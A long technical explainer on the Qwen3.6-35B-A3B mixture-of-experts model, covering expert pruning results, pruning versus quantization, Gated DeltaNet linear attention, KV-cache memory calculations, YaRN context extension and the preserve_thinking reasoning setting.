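Pruning permanently removes experts from the model. This saves memory, but computation stays about the same because the router still picks eight experts from those that remain.

Jha wanted a model that only needed to be good at coding. For calibration, he first ran 3.15 million tokens of sample text through Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. About 70 percent of the text was programming exercises, tool-calling dialogues and records of software agents at work, and the rest was general conversation. He then scored each expert with REAP, a published rule that multiplies the expert's router weight by the length of its output vector and averages the result over the tokens routed to it. An expert with a low score adds little even when the router picks it. Jha deleted the lowest-scoring experts in each layer and did not retrain the model.

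He tested the results on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which contain 164 and 378 short Python problems. For each problem, the model writes a function, and the software runs it against a set of tests.

| Experts kept | Total parameters | Perplexity, code | Perplexity, general chat | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 36.0 billion | 5.38 | 5.20 | 89.0% | 77.2% |
| 75% | 27.0 billion | 5.42 | 5.80 | 89.0% | 75.9% |
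| 50% | 19.0 billion | 5.49 | 12.00 | 89.6% | 72.8% |
| 37.5% | 15.0 billion | 5.89 | 30.99 | 86.0% | 73.3% |
| 25% | 10.9 billion | 5.45 | 30.92 | 78.7% | 65.9% |

With half the experts removed, the model's HumanEval+ score does not change by more than the margin of error, which runs from a loss of 3.1 points to a gain of 4.3. Its MBPP+ score drops by 4.5 points, which is statistically significant. Perplexity on general chat more than doubles, so most of the damage is outside coding, as Jha intended.

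With a quarter of the experts left, the model loses about ten points on HumanEval+ and eleven on MBPP+. Jha recovered part of this loss by briefly training the reduced model further on the original model's answers. He trained the routers and small additions to the attention layers and shared experts, and left the routed experts unchanged. The training took under three hours on one desktop machine and raised HumanEval+ from 78.7 to 84.1 percent and MBPP+ from 65.9 to 68.5 percent.

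The pruned model's performance depends heavily on which experts are kept. When Jha kept a random half of them, the model solved only 31.1 percent of HumanEval+, but its perplexity on code was 4.82, better than the intact model's 5.38. Choosing among the pruned models by perplexity alone would therefore have meant picking one that fails most of the problems.

REAP was the best of the rules Jha tried on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, but not on Gemma-4-26B-A4B. Removing half of Gemma's experts with REAP lowered its HumanEval+ score from 92.7 to 76.2 percent, while a simpler rule that keeps the experts with the most routing mass scored 89.0 percent. With a quarter of its experts, Qwen still worked under REAP, but the simpler rule left it unable to complete the coding tests. Jha does not explain the reversal and advises testing the rules on each model.

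### Conflicting results from other pruning studies

Two later studies also removed half the experts and found much larger losses in coding. *Fine-Grained Units, Flat Decisions* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) pruned the same model using REAP and a related rule, MAN, which ignores the router's weights. It tested the model on HumanEval, which has the same problems as HumanEval+ but fewer checks. *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models* (Tseng, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) pruned Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and tested it on LiveCodeBench, a set of harder, competition-style programming problems. It compared REAP with a new method, HOPE, which also takes account of how strongly pairs of experts work together.

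| Study | Rule and calibration text | Test | All experts | Half the experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jha | REAP, mostly code | HumanEval+ | 89.0 | 89.6 |
| Xu and colleagues | REAP, the method's own settings | HumanEval | 84.2 | 1.2 |
| Xu and colleagues | MAN, the method's own settings | HumanEval | 84.2 | 30.5 |
| Tseng and colleagues | REAP, programming exercises | LiveCodeBench | 64.3 | 28.5 |
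| Tseng and colleagues | REAP, software-agent records | LiveCodeBench | 64.3 | 51.3 |
| Tseng and colleagues | HOPE, programming exercises | LiveCodeBench | 64.3 | 48.0 |
| Tseng and colleagues | HOPE, software-agent records | LiveCodeBench | 64.3 | 53.0 |

Differences in calibration text probably explain some of the conflict. In Tseng and colleagues' results, REAP loses 36 points when calibrated on one kind of coding text and 13 when calibrated on another. Jha used a mixture of both kinds and general conversation.

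The test conditions also differ. Jha turned thinking mode off, whereas Xu and colleagues limited every answer to 2,048 tokens and may have left it on. Even their unpruned model scored only 24.8 percent on MATH500, a set of competition problems, and 20.2 percent on GPQA-Diamond, where guessing among four options would give about 25. Many answers seem to have reached the limit before finishing. Their own method, which removes units inside each expert but keeps every expert, raised the MATH500 score to 52.8 percent when it removed half of the units. The trimmed model is more likely to have written shorter answers than to have become better at mathematics. On HumanEval, it scored only 35.4 percent with a quarter of the units removed but 75.6 percent with half removed, which is hard to explain as a simple loss of capacity.

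These problems make Xu and colleagues' exact figures unreliable, but the token limit alone is unlikely to explain a fall from 84 to 1 percent. Jha's result at 50 percent therefore holds for his calibration text and kind of test, but may not hold for others. Smaller cuts look safer. When Tseng and colleagues removed 30 percent of the experts with REAP, the pruned model's LiveCodeBench score stayed within about a point of the full model's with either calibration text.

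### Pruning or quantization

Instead of pruning experts, a developer who is short of memory can quantize the model, which keeps every expert but stores each parameter with fewer bits. Jha compared quantized versions of the full and half-pruned Qwen3.6-35B-A3B at similar file sizes, with the pruned versions quantized less severely.

| Size | Version | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.4 GB | Half the experts, 4-bit | 90.2% | 72.0% |
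| 13.0 GB | All experts, 2-bit (IQ2_M format) | 89.6% | 73.0% |
| 13.3 GB | Half the experts, 5-bit | 91.5% | 74.9% |
| 13.5 GB | All experts, 2-bit (Q2_K format) | 84.8% | 75.4% |
| 17.1 GB | All experts, 3-bit | 89.0% | 77.5% |
| 19.75 GB | Half the experts, 8-bit | 89.6% | 72.8% |
| 22.3 GB | All experts, 4-bit | 88.4% | 75.9% |

At 17 GB and above, quantization is a better choice than pruning. The full model at 3 bits is smaller than the pruned model at 8 bits and scores 4.8 points higher on MBPP+, a significant difference. Jha recommends pruning only when there is too little memory for a 3-bit version of the full model.

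The case for pruning below that size is weaker than this advice suggests. It rests on the 5-bit pruned model's 6.7-point lead over the Q2_K version on HumanEval+. The pruned model has no significant advantage on either test over IQ2_M, the other 2-bit format, which is slightly smaller. The comparison also covers only coding, and pruning does most of its damage on other tasks. Chen and Yao likewise favour quantization for this architecture, because any set of experts broad enough for both code and encyclopedia text would be nearly as large as the full set.

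### How specialized the experts are

The routing measurements show that different subjects use different experts. Jha tested whether a model could still write code if it kept only the experts most specific to code. He scored each expert by its importance for code divided by its importance for general text and kept the half with the highest ratios. The resulting model solved 20.1 percent of HumanEval+, less than the model with randomly chosen experts. This method removed experts that matter equally for all subjects, and Jha concludes that they do shared work, such as handling syntax and formatting, that code also needs.

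Studies of other models are consistent with this. Herbst, Lee and Wermter (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, describe experts as specialists in small operations, such as joining word fragments or closing a format correctly. They report that experts for subject knowledge are mostly in the middle and later layers. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026), a pre-registered study of Cohere's Command A Plus, found that most of the apparent division into modules disappeared in a causal test.

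Jha also looked for individual experts that particular problems depend on. He switched off random halves of the experts in 2,000 pairs of runs and estimated each expert's effect on the model's predictions. The estimates from two halves of the data barely agreed. Their lists of the 64 most important experts shared 16.7 experts on average, when chance would give 16. He also checked whether the full model relied more on the deleted experts for problems that the quarter-size model failed. The difference was only about one percentage point, which could be chance. Heavy pruning seems to weaken the model generally, with no clear link between the experts removed and the skills lost.

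The experts are not interchangeable. Tsao, Lin and Wang (2026), in *Is MoE Routing a Huffman Code?*, argue that most experts in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B are close to duplicates because they are active during the same types of reasoning step and at similar points in a solution. But when they switched off 10 percent of the experts, chosen from these similar pairs, the GSM8K score fell from 93.6 to 91.9 percent, and at 20 percent it fell to 75.7. Tseng and colleagues removed half the experts from the same model with REAP and still measured 90 to 94 percent on GSM8K. Two experts can be active at the same moments and contribute different things, so the size of an expert's contribution is a better guide to whether it can be removed than when it is active.

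### From short functions to agent work

Alibaba promotes Qwen3.6-35B-A3B for agentic coding, which is very different from writing one short Python function from a clear description, as HumanEval+ and MBPP+ require. An agent has to read a bug report, find the relevant files in a large project, call tools in the right format, interpret error messages and keep track of what it has already tried. Much of the text involved is ordinary language, and Jha's pruned model became much worse at predicting ordinary conversation.

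Small losses can also add up over many steps. Suppose a task takes 50 steps and each has to succeed. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time would finish about 61 percent of such tasks, while one at 98 percent would finish about 36 percent. On a test of single steps, the two models would differ by only one percentage point.

Real agents can correct some of their mistakes, which can offset some of the loss from compression. Jha gave each model one chance to repair its failed programs after seeing the failing input and the expected output. The compressed models gained more from this than the 8-bit version of the full model did. The full model at 2 bits ended at 86.0 percent over both tests, about level with the 8-bit version at 85.8. The model with a quarter of its experts also improved but still finished 6.5 points behind the 2-bit one. This is a very short form of agent work,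 though, and the models were shown the correct output and had no project to search.

Tseng and colleagues tested three pruned models on SWE-Bench Pro, which is closer to real agent work because it sets long software problems in existing projects. With half the experts removed, HOPE beat REAP in every comparison, by 2.8 points on average and by up to 6.1. Which experts are removed therefore affects agent work too, and a rule that does well on short functions may not be the best one for it. None of these studies ran a pruned Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on SWE-bench Verified or Terminal-Bench 2.0, two agent benchmarks for which Alibaba reports the full model's scores.

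## How the model remembers earlier text

Information about earlier tokens reaches the current one only through the attention part of each layer. The model has ten groups of four layers. In each group, the first three layers use Gated DeltaNet, which has a fixed-size memory, and the fourth uses gated full attention, whose memory grows with the text.

### Ordinary attention and its cache

In ordinary attention, the layer multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. The value is the information the token can pass on, and the key works like a label for it. To find the relevant tokens, the layer compares the current token's query with the keys of all tokens so far. The output for token *t* is a weighted sum of their values:

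*oₜ* = *a₁v₁* + *a₂v₂* + … + *aₜvₜ*

Each weight *aᵢ* is proportional to exp(*qₜ* · *kᵢ* / √*d*), where *d* is the number of entries in a key, and the weights add up to 1. This is the same softmax function that the router uses.

The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change as the text gets longer, so the software stores them in the KV cache instead of computing them again. Each new token adds a fixed amount to the size of the cache and to the work of producing the next token. Token 1,000 takes 1,000 comparisons per head (one of several copies of this procedure that run side by side), and token 100,000 takes 100,000. Doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the total number of comparisons, which reaches about 34 billion for each head in each layer at 262,144 tokens.

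### Linear attention

Linear attention leaves out the softmax and weights each value directly by *kᵢ* · *qₜ*. The layer can then do the sum in a different order:

*oₜ* = *v₁*(*k₁* · *qₜ*) + … + *vₜ*(*kₜ* · *qₜ*) = (*v₁k₁*ᵀ + … + *vₜkₜ*ᵀ) *qₜ*

Here *vk*ᵀ is a matrix that contains every number in *v* multiplied by every number in *k*. The sum in brackets does not involve the query, so the layer can keep it as a running total, *S*, and discard the individual keys and values:

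*Sₜ* = *Sₜ₋₁* + *vₜkₜ*ᵀ,  *oₜ* = *Sₜqₜ*

*S* stays the same size, and the 200,000th token takes no more work than the first.

*Gated Delta Networks* (Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh, 2024), the paper that introduced Gated DeltaNet, treats *S* as a memory that stores values under keys. If a key has length 1 and is perpendicular to all the other stored keys, multiplying *S* by it returns exactly the value stored under it. But plain linear attention only adds to *S* and never removes anything, so when two tokens store different values under the same key, reading that key returns their sum.

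Two earlier designs each fixed part of this problem. Mamba2 multiplies the whole matrix by a number between 0 and 1 before adding anything, so all old content fades at the same rate, including items the model still needs. DeltaNet removes the old value stored under a key before writing the new one, but it changes only one key per token, so it is slow to clear the memory when the text moves to a new subject.

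### The gated delta rule

Gated DeltaNet combines the two. Its update is

*Sₜ* = *αₜSₜ₋₁*(*I* − *βₜkₜkₜ*ᵀ) + *βₜvₜkₜ*ᵀ

and the read-out is still *oₜ* = *Sₜqₜ*. The symbols are:

- *Sₜ₋₁* and *Sₜ*, the memory matrix before and after token *t*
- *qₜ*, *kₜ* and *vₜ*, the token's query, key and value
- *αₜ*, the decay gate, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the old memory survives
- *βₜ*, the write strength, also between 0 and 1
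- *I*, the identity matrix, which leaves any vector unchanged

The Qwen Team's *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), a technical report on a later model, splits the same update into steps that are easier to follow:

1. Shrink the old memory: *S′* = *αₜSₜ₋₁*.
2. Look up what is stored under the new key and subtract it from the new value: *e* = *vₜ* − *S′kₜ*.
3. Write the difference back under that key: *Sₜ* = *S′* + *βₜekₜ*ᵀ.

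When *β* is 1, the new value fully replaces the old one, and when *β* is 0, the layer writes nothing. An *α* near 0 clears the whole memory at once. The layer computes both numbers from the current token's vector, so it can learn during training to store information from some tokens and to clear the memory after others.

The correction in steps 2 and 3 is also one step of gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks. It reduces the squared difference between the value the memory returns for *kₜ* and the value it should return. *S* therefore behaves like a tiny network that keeps training while the model reads, with *β* as its learning rate.

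### Overwriting a stored value

Suppose each key and value has only two numbers. The memory holds the value (3, 1) under the key (1, 0) and the value (2, 5) under the key (0, 1). The values form the columns of the matrix *S*, so its rows are (3, 2) and (1, 5).

A new token arrives with the key (1, 0) and the value (7, 4), and *α* and *β* are both 1. Reading *S* with the new key gives the old value, (3, 1). The difference is (7, 4) − (3, 1) = (4, 3). Writing this difference under (1, 0) adds 4 and 3 to the first column of *S*, so its rows become (7, 2) and (4, 5). The key (1, 0) now returns (7, 4), and the value under (0, 1) is unchanged.

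Other settings give these results:

| Update | Value under (1, 0) | Value under (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the new token | (3, 1) | (2, 5) |
| Plain linear attention | (10, 5) | (2, 5) |
| Delta rule, *α* = 1, *β* = 1 | (7, 4) | (2, 5) |
| Delta rule, *α* = 1, *β* = 0.5 | (5, 2.5) | (2, 5) |
| Delta rule, *α* = 0.9, *β* = 1 | (7, 4) | (1.8, 4.5) |

Plain linear attention returns the sum of the old and new values rather than either one. In the last row, the decay gate has also weakened the value unrelated to the new token.

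### Inside a Gated DeltaNet layer

According to the model card on Hugging Face, each Gated DeltaNet layer has 32 heads for values and 16 for queries and keys, all with vectors of 128 numbers. Two value heads therefore share each query and key. Each value head has its own memory of 128 × 128 numbers, for a total of 524,288 per layer.

Before the update, a short convolution blends each token's query, key and value with those of the tokens just before it. The diagram *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B Architecture* gives its width as four, which covers the current token and the previous three. This gives the layer direct access to local patterns, such as the order of word pieces, which a compressed memory handles badly. The layer then scales queries and keys to length 1, which keeps the correction step stable. After the read-out, it normalises the result, applies a gate and converts the combined output of all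 the heads back to 2,048 numbers.

Each update depends on the one before, so processing a long prompt token by token would be very slow on a graphics processor. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh derived an equivalent calculation that processes the text in chunks, using large matrix multiplications. In their tests, adding the decay gate to DeltaNet hardly affected training speed. The model uses single-token updates only when it is generating text.

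### Where a fixed-size memory fails

At most 128 keys of 128 numbers can all be perpendicular. With more keys than that, stored values have to overlap. The two-dimensional memory above is full with two keys. If a third token stores (10, 10) under the key (0.6, 0.8), with *α* and *β* at 1, the value under (1, 0) changes from (7, 4) to (9.52, 6.16), although no token has stored a new value under that key.

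Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh measured the effect with "needle in a haystack" tests, in which a model has to return one item hidden in a long text. They trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Passkey in repetitive filler, 8K tokens | Number in essays, 4K tokens | Long identifier in essays, 4K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
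| Mamba2 (decay only) | 30.4 | 56.2 | 4.6 |
| DeltaNet (delta rule only) | 98.8 | 18.6 | 22.4 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 91.8 | 92.2 | 27.6 |

The first test contains little worth storing besides the passkey, so the main risk is that the passkey fades, as it does in Mamba2. In real essays, DeltaNet's memory fills up with other material. Gated DeltaNet handles both problems, but its score on long identifiers still falls from 86.6 percent at 1,000 tokens to 27.6 percent at 4,000. Its score for numbers also drops to 29.6 percent at 8,000 tokens, though that is twice the training length.

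Gated DeltaNet averaged 30.6 percent on six tests of recall from real documents, while an ordinary transformer averaged 37.0 percent. But Gated DeltaNet was better at predicting Wikipedia text, with a perplexity of 16.42 against the transformer's 18.53 (lower is better). A model can therefore predict text well in general but recall specific details poorly. That would be a serious weakness in a coding model, which often has to copy a file path or function name exactly from much earlier in the text. With added attention over the most recent 2,048 tokens, Gated DeltaNet averaged 39.0 percent on the recall tests, more than the transformer.

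### Why one layer in four keeps full attention

A few full-attention layers can supply the missing recall. In *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with six kinds of linear attention and different proportions of full attention. The proportion hardly affected the models' scores on general language tests. On RULER, a set of retrieval tests for long texts, purely linear models scored between about 0.1 and 0.35, and an ordinary transformer scored about 0.42. With three linear layers for each full-attention layer, most designs came close to the transformer's score or passed it. Wang and colleagues recommend three to six linear layers for each full-attention layer. Their largest models had 1.3 billion parameters and a window of 4,096 tokens, so the study cannot establish the best ratio for a model with a window of 262,144 tokens.

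Alibaba's own experiments used models closer in size to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. When Alibaba Cloud introduced the design in Qwen3-Next, it reported that the three-to-one mixture consistently beat models with only one kind of layer, but gave no figures. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* gives some, from three mixture-of-experts models that the Qwen Team trained. All three were based on the Qwen3.5 architecture and had 25 billion total and 3 billion active parameters. One used full attention in every layer. Another used Gated DeltaNet in three of every four layers, and the third used sliding-window attention, which covers only the latest 128 tokens, in the same proportion.

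| Test | Full attention | Sliding-window hybrid | Gated DeltaNet hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 62.65 | 66.30 | 66.26 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 49.40 | 45.48 | 53.98 |
| EvalPlus (Python functions) | 51.01 | 52.12 | 49.71 |
| MultiPL-E (code in several languages) | 39.73 | 41.93 | 47.48 |
| Average of nine tests | 49.87 | 51.15 | 53.81 |

The Gated DeltaNet hybrid beat full attention on eight of the nine tests, all but the coding test EvalPlus, so the more efficient design did not reduce quality here. However, the experiment compares kinds of layer at only one ratio, and none of the tests, which include a second coding test, is designed to measure recall from a long text.

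According to the guide *What Broke & Why*, the three-to-one ratio gives the lowest validation perplexity, and three teams arrived at it independently. The guide says that a one-to-one ratio wastes cache memory and a seven-to-one ratio loses recall. Alibaba has kept the three-to-one ratio since. *PrefixChain* (2026), a study of caching, describes the same block of four layers in Qwen3.8-27B. LMSYS's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026) calls the model of that name an early preview of the Qwen4 architecture. That model also uses Gated DeltaNet in three of every four layers, but its remaining layers use sparse attention, which selects only some blocks of the earlier text.

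The linear-attention layers also contribute to retrieval. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) tested several hybrid models on looking up entries in a dictionary placed in the prompt. Removing only the earliest linear-attention layer cut accuracy to 5 percent or less. The study found that the linear layers preserve the identity of the tokens and build the query that a full-attention layer then uses to search.

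Shin (2026), in *Joint KV-Cache and Recurrent-State Quantization in Hybrid Linear-Attention LLMs*, separated the two memories in another way, by storing each with fewer bits. In Qwen3.5-4B, a smaller model with the same two kinds of layer, retrieval from long texts got worse only when the KV cache was cut to 2 bits, and a 4-bit DeltaNet memory did not hurt it. But on the GSM8K math test, an 8-bit DeltaNet memory lowered the score from 60.0 to 34.5 percent, while a 4-bit KV cache left it at 59.5.

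This is partly because each DeltaNet update starts from the rounded memory left by the previous one, so errors can build up over a long chain of reasoning. Rounding a stored key makes that key slightly wrong but does not affect the others. When Shin added each rounding error back in at the next step, the 8-bit version recovered to 60.0 percent. Shin tested models of up to 9 billion parameters, so the exact figures may differ for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

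### Shared heads and the output gate

The ten full-attention layers differ from ordinary attention layers in two main ways. First, their query heads share keys and values. Each layer has 16 query heads but only 2 key-value heads, with 256 numbers per vector, so each group of eight query heads applies different queries to the same stored keys. This method, called grouped-query attention, makes the KV cache one-eighth the size it would be if each query head had its own keys and values.

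The second is a gate on the output. If *o* is the combined output of the 16 heads and *x* is the current token's vector, the layer computes

*o′* = *o* ⊙ sigmoid(*W*_gate *x*)

before the final matrix that returns the result to 2,048 numbers. According to *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B Architecture*, the query matrix is twice the usual size and produces the gate along with the queries. By calculation, each of the 4,096 output numbers gets its own gate value, at a cost of about 8.4 million parameters per layer.

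Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, tested more than 30 variants of this idea at Alibaba. Their main experiments used a mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion total and 2.5 billion active parameters, trained on 400 billion tokens.

| Change to the model | Added parameters | Perplexity | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 6.026 | 58.79 | 52.92 |
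| Four more experts | 400 million | 5.964 | 58.84 | 52.54 |
| 48 query heads instead of 32 | 201 million | 5.953 | 58.45 | 53.30 |
| Gate on each output number | 201 million | 5.761 | 60.82 | 55.27 |
| One gate per head | 1.6 million | 5.792 | 60.05 | 54.44 |
| Gate after the final matrix | 100 million | 6.017 | 59.41 | 50.87 |

The gate improves the model more than adding the same number of parameters as extra heads. Its position matters much more than its size, and a single gate per head achieves most of the improvement with 1.6 million parameters. Without a gate, the value matrix and the final matrix are two linear steps in a row, which are equivalent to a single, more limited one. A gate between them prevents this, but a gate after both does not.

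The gate also lets a head contribute nothing. Softmax weights must add up to 1, so a head has to assign its full weight even when no token is relevant. In practice, much of that weight goes to the first token of the text, which researchers call an attention sink. In the model without gates, the first token received 46.7 percent of all attention on average. With gates it received 4.8 percent, and the average gate value was only 0.116, so the gates suppress most of the heads' output. When the team restricted the gates to values between 0.5 and 1, the first token's share rose back to 45.1 percent and about half of the perplexity gain disappeared.

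Gates also made training more stable. At a high learning rate, a dense model with 1.7 billion parameters failed to train without gates and trained normally with them. Gates made little difference on RULER at 32,000 tokens (79.8 with them, 79.5 without), but after the team extended the context window to 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 and the ungated one 31.7. Gates increased running time by less than 2 percent.

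These models used full attention in every layer. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B uses it in only ten of its 40 layers, so the size of the benefit may differ.

### How much memory the text takes

The size of the KV cache follows from the published dimensions. Each full-attention layer stores a key and a value of 256 numbers for each of its two key-value heads. At the usual 16 bits, or 2 bytes, per number, one token takes

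10 layers × 2 heads × 256 numbers × 2 (key and value) × 2 bytes = 20,480 bytes,

or 20 KiB. A full window of 262,144 tokens takes 5 GiB. If all 40 layers used full attention with the same heads, it would take 20 GiB. Anyone estimating the model's memory use should therefore count only ten layers. A calculator that multiplies by all 40, as is correct for an ordinary transformer, gives a figure four times too high.

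The Gated DeltaNet memories take

30 layers × 32 heads × 128 × 128 numbers × 2 bytes = 31,457,280 bytes,

or about 31 MB (30 MiB), for a text of any length.

| Tokens | KV cache, 10 layers | KV cache if all 40 layers used full attention | Gated DeltaNet memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,536 | 30 MiB | 120 MiB | 30 MiB |
| 8,192 | 160 MiB | 640 MiB | 30 MiB |
| 32,768 | 640 MiB | 2.5 GiB | 30 MiB |
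| 131,072 | 2.5 GiB | 10 GiB | 30 MiB |
| 262,144 | 5 GiB | 20 GiB | 30 MiB |

The two kinds of memory are the same size at 1,536 tokens. The DeltaNet memories are larger in shorter texts, and they make up less than 1 percent of the total when the context window is full.

Some software stores the DeltaNet memories at 32 bits, which doubles their size to about 63 MB. *KVBuffer* (2026) does this by default in its serving experiments. The convolutions also need the last three tokens' inputs, which add between 1 and 3 MiB depending on precision. Measurements of a related model, Qwen3.5-4B, support these calculations. *Tandem* (2026), a study of hybrid models on mobile chips, reports 50.25 MiB of fixed memory and 32 KiB of KV cache per token for that model. The same formulas give 48 MiB at 32 bits, before the convolution inputs, and exactly 32 KiB per token.

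Software cannot rewind the compact memory to an earlier point in the text. To go back to token 350, it can cut the KV cache off after 350 entries, but the DeltaNet memories already contain everything that came later, mixed together. The software must either have saved a copy of those memories at token 350 or process the text again from an earlier copy. This affects any program that reuses the same opening text for several requests, as coding agents often do with their instructions and tool descriptions.

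## Long-context features

To use a long text, the model must track the order of its tokens as well as their content. The Gated DeltaNet layers capture order through their updates, because each update builds on the one before. The full-attention layers have no such sequential updates, so they need explicit information about position.

### Rotary position encoding

The ten full-attention layers use rotary position encoding, which groups the numbers in parts of each query and key into pairs, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and rotates it by an angle that grows with the token's position. If a pair turns by *θ* per token, a query pair at position *m* turns by *mθ* and a key pair at position *n* turns by *nθ*. Their contribution to the attention score depends on the angle between them, so the rotation affects it only through the distance *m* − *n*. For a query pair and a key pair that are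 both (1, 0) before rotation, the contribution is cos((*m* − *n*)*θ*).

According to the Hugging Face model card, only 64 of the 256 numbers in each head carry position information. They form 32 pairs, and with the card's base value of 10,000,000 the angles per token are

*θⱼ* = 10,000,000^(−*j*/32), for *j* = 0 to 31

The fastest pair of numbers turns once every 6.3 tokens, which helps the model tell neighbouring tokens apart. The slowest would take about 38 million tokens to turn once, so it changes noticeably only over very long distances. The other 192 numbers do not rotate, so the model uses them to compare content in the same way at any distance.

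Images and video need more than one coordinate, so the settings divide the 32 pairs into groups of 11, 11 and 10 for time, height and width. A text token has the same value for all three coordinates, which gives ordinary rotary encoding.

### Extending the window with YaRN

A model can fail badly on texts much longer than those in its training. *Jet-Long* (2026) measured the perplexity of Qwen3-8B-Base on books as 9.18 at 64,000 tokens, 19.21 at 96,000 and 79.37 at 128,000. With the study's method of adjusting positions, perplexity stayed below 9 at all three lengths. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B may behave differently because, unlike Qwen3-8B, it does not use full attention in every layer, but its full-attention layers have the same problem. Within the training window, the fast pairs turn many times and cover every angle. The slow pairs cover only part of a circle, and a longer text takes them to angles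 that did not occur in training.

A simple remedy is to divide all positions by four, which squeezes a text four times as long into the familiar range. But this also slows the fast pairs, and the model becomes worse at telling neighbouring tokens apart. YaRN, which Bowen Peng and colleagues introduced in 2023, slows only the pairs that need it. The new angle per token is

*θ′* = *γθ* + (1 − *γ*)*θ*/*s*

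where *s* is the scaling factor and *γ* depends on how often the pair turns within the original window. For pairs with more than 32 turns, *γ* is 1 and nothing changes. For pairs with less than one turn, *γ* is 0 and the pair slows by the full factor. In between, *γ* changes gradually.

The next table applies these limits, which are common software defaults, to the model's 262,144-token window and a factor of 4.

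| Pairs | Tokens for one full turn | Turns in the native window | Effect of YaRN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 fastest | 6 to 7,300 | 36 or more | none |
| 7 in the middle | 12,000 to 247,000 | 1.1 to 22 | partly slowed |
| 10 slowest | 408,000 to 38 million | 0.64 or fewer | slowed to a quarter of their speed |

YaRN also multiplies the attention scores by a constant, about 1.3 for a fourfold extension. This makes attention more selective, which helps when there are many more tokens. Peng and colleagues chose the limits of 1 and 32 turns for Meta's LLaMA models, so they may not be the best values for this one. YaRN does not help the Gated DeltaNet layers, whose fixed-size memories have to cover four times as much text.

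The Qwen team's settings apply a factor of 4.0 to 262,144 tokens, which would give 1,048,576 tokens. The team sets the maximum at 1,010,000 and does not explain the difference on the model card.

Extending the window may make the model perform worse on shorter texts. The Qwen team warns that all the notable open-source frameworks apply a fixed factor whatever the length of the text, so a 5,000-token prompt gets the same slowed rotations as a million-token one. The team gives no figure for the loss. It advises turning YaRN on only for long texts and choosing the smallest suitable factor, such as 2.0 for about 524,288 tokens. vLLM's guide to running the model, *Qwen/Qwen3.6-35B-A3B*, repeats this advice and lists the extension as an option that is off by default.

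### Keeping earlier reasoning

By default, the prompt includes only the reasoning the model has written since the latest user message. An agent working through one request can therefore still use its reasoning from before each tool call. When the user sends another message, the software removes that reasoning from the prompt but keeps the visible answers, tool calls and results. The preserve_thinking setting keeps all the reasoning too. Developers could also put old reasoning back into the prompt for earlier Qwen models, but the Qwen team says it gave Qwen3.6 additional training to use it.

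TokenFeed's *qwen36 knows what it was thinking if you let it* reports a test from Reddit that shows the difference preserve_thinking makes. A user asked the model to think of two 20-digit numbers and reveal only one. Without preserve_thinking, the model later denied that there was a second number, because its only record of that number was in the deleted reasoning. The test is also a quick way to check whether the setting is on.

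Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a login bug, then to add a test for it, and finally to update the documentation. With invented token counts, the model's prompt at the start of the third request would contain:

| Part of the prompt | Default | With preserve_thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and tool descriptions | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Request to fix the bug | 200 | 200 |
| Reasoning about the bug | removed | 3,000 |
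| Tool calls, results and answer about the bug | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Request to add a test | 100 | 100 |
| Reasoning about the test | removed | 2,000 |
| Tool calls, results and answer about the test | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Request to update the documentation | 100 | 100 |
| **Total** | **20,400** | **25,400** |

By default, the agent can see what it changed in the code but not why it rejected other fixes. With preserve_thinking, it can see both, but the preserved reasoning uses 5,000 tokens, which take up about 2 percent of the native window and add about 100 MB to the KV cache. Preserved reasoning can use much more in a long session. The Qwen team recommends allowing 32,768 output tokens for most queries, and eight replies of that length would fill the native window by themselves.

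The longer prompt can still be quicker to process. Software can reuse stored results only up to the first token that differs from the previous prompt, because each later result depends on the text before it. With preserve_thinking, the old text stays the same, so the model processes only the 100 tokens of the new request. By default, the reasoning about the test is removed, which changes the prompt from that point on. The model then has to reprocess the 4,000 tokens of tool calls, results and answer that followed the reasoning, along with the new request.

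Gated DeltaNet can make this worse, because software cannot return its memories to an earlier state. Unless the software saved a copy from before the point of change, it has to process all 20,400 tokens again. vLLM still describes its reuse of earlier prompts for this kind of layer as experimental.

Preserving the reasoning does not help if something else changes the prompt. A developer's note in Japanese, *Claude Codeにおけるllama.cppのQwen3.5 KVキャッシュ無効化問題のメモ* (2026), describes a case with Qwen3.5 in which the coding tool Claude Code put a changing header into each request. This forced the local software to reprocess more than 24,000 tokens and delayed every request by two to three minutes. The developer's solution was to turn the header off.

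### Evidence on the claimed savings

The Qwen team says preserve_thinking can make an agent's decisions more consistent and often reduces total token use, because the model repeats less of its reasoning. Alibaba Cloud recommends it for agentic tasks, though the launch post's sample code leaves it off. Neither gives measurements, and no one seems to have independently tested the reduction in tokens on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Studies of other models give mixed results.

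In the most detailed study, *Think or Remember*, Wisznia, Groba Alonso and colleagues (2026) stopped agents partway through a task and continued each one twice, once with its earlier reasoning and once without it. They estimated cost from the amount of arithmetic, assuming that the server could reuse both old prompts and the model's output.

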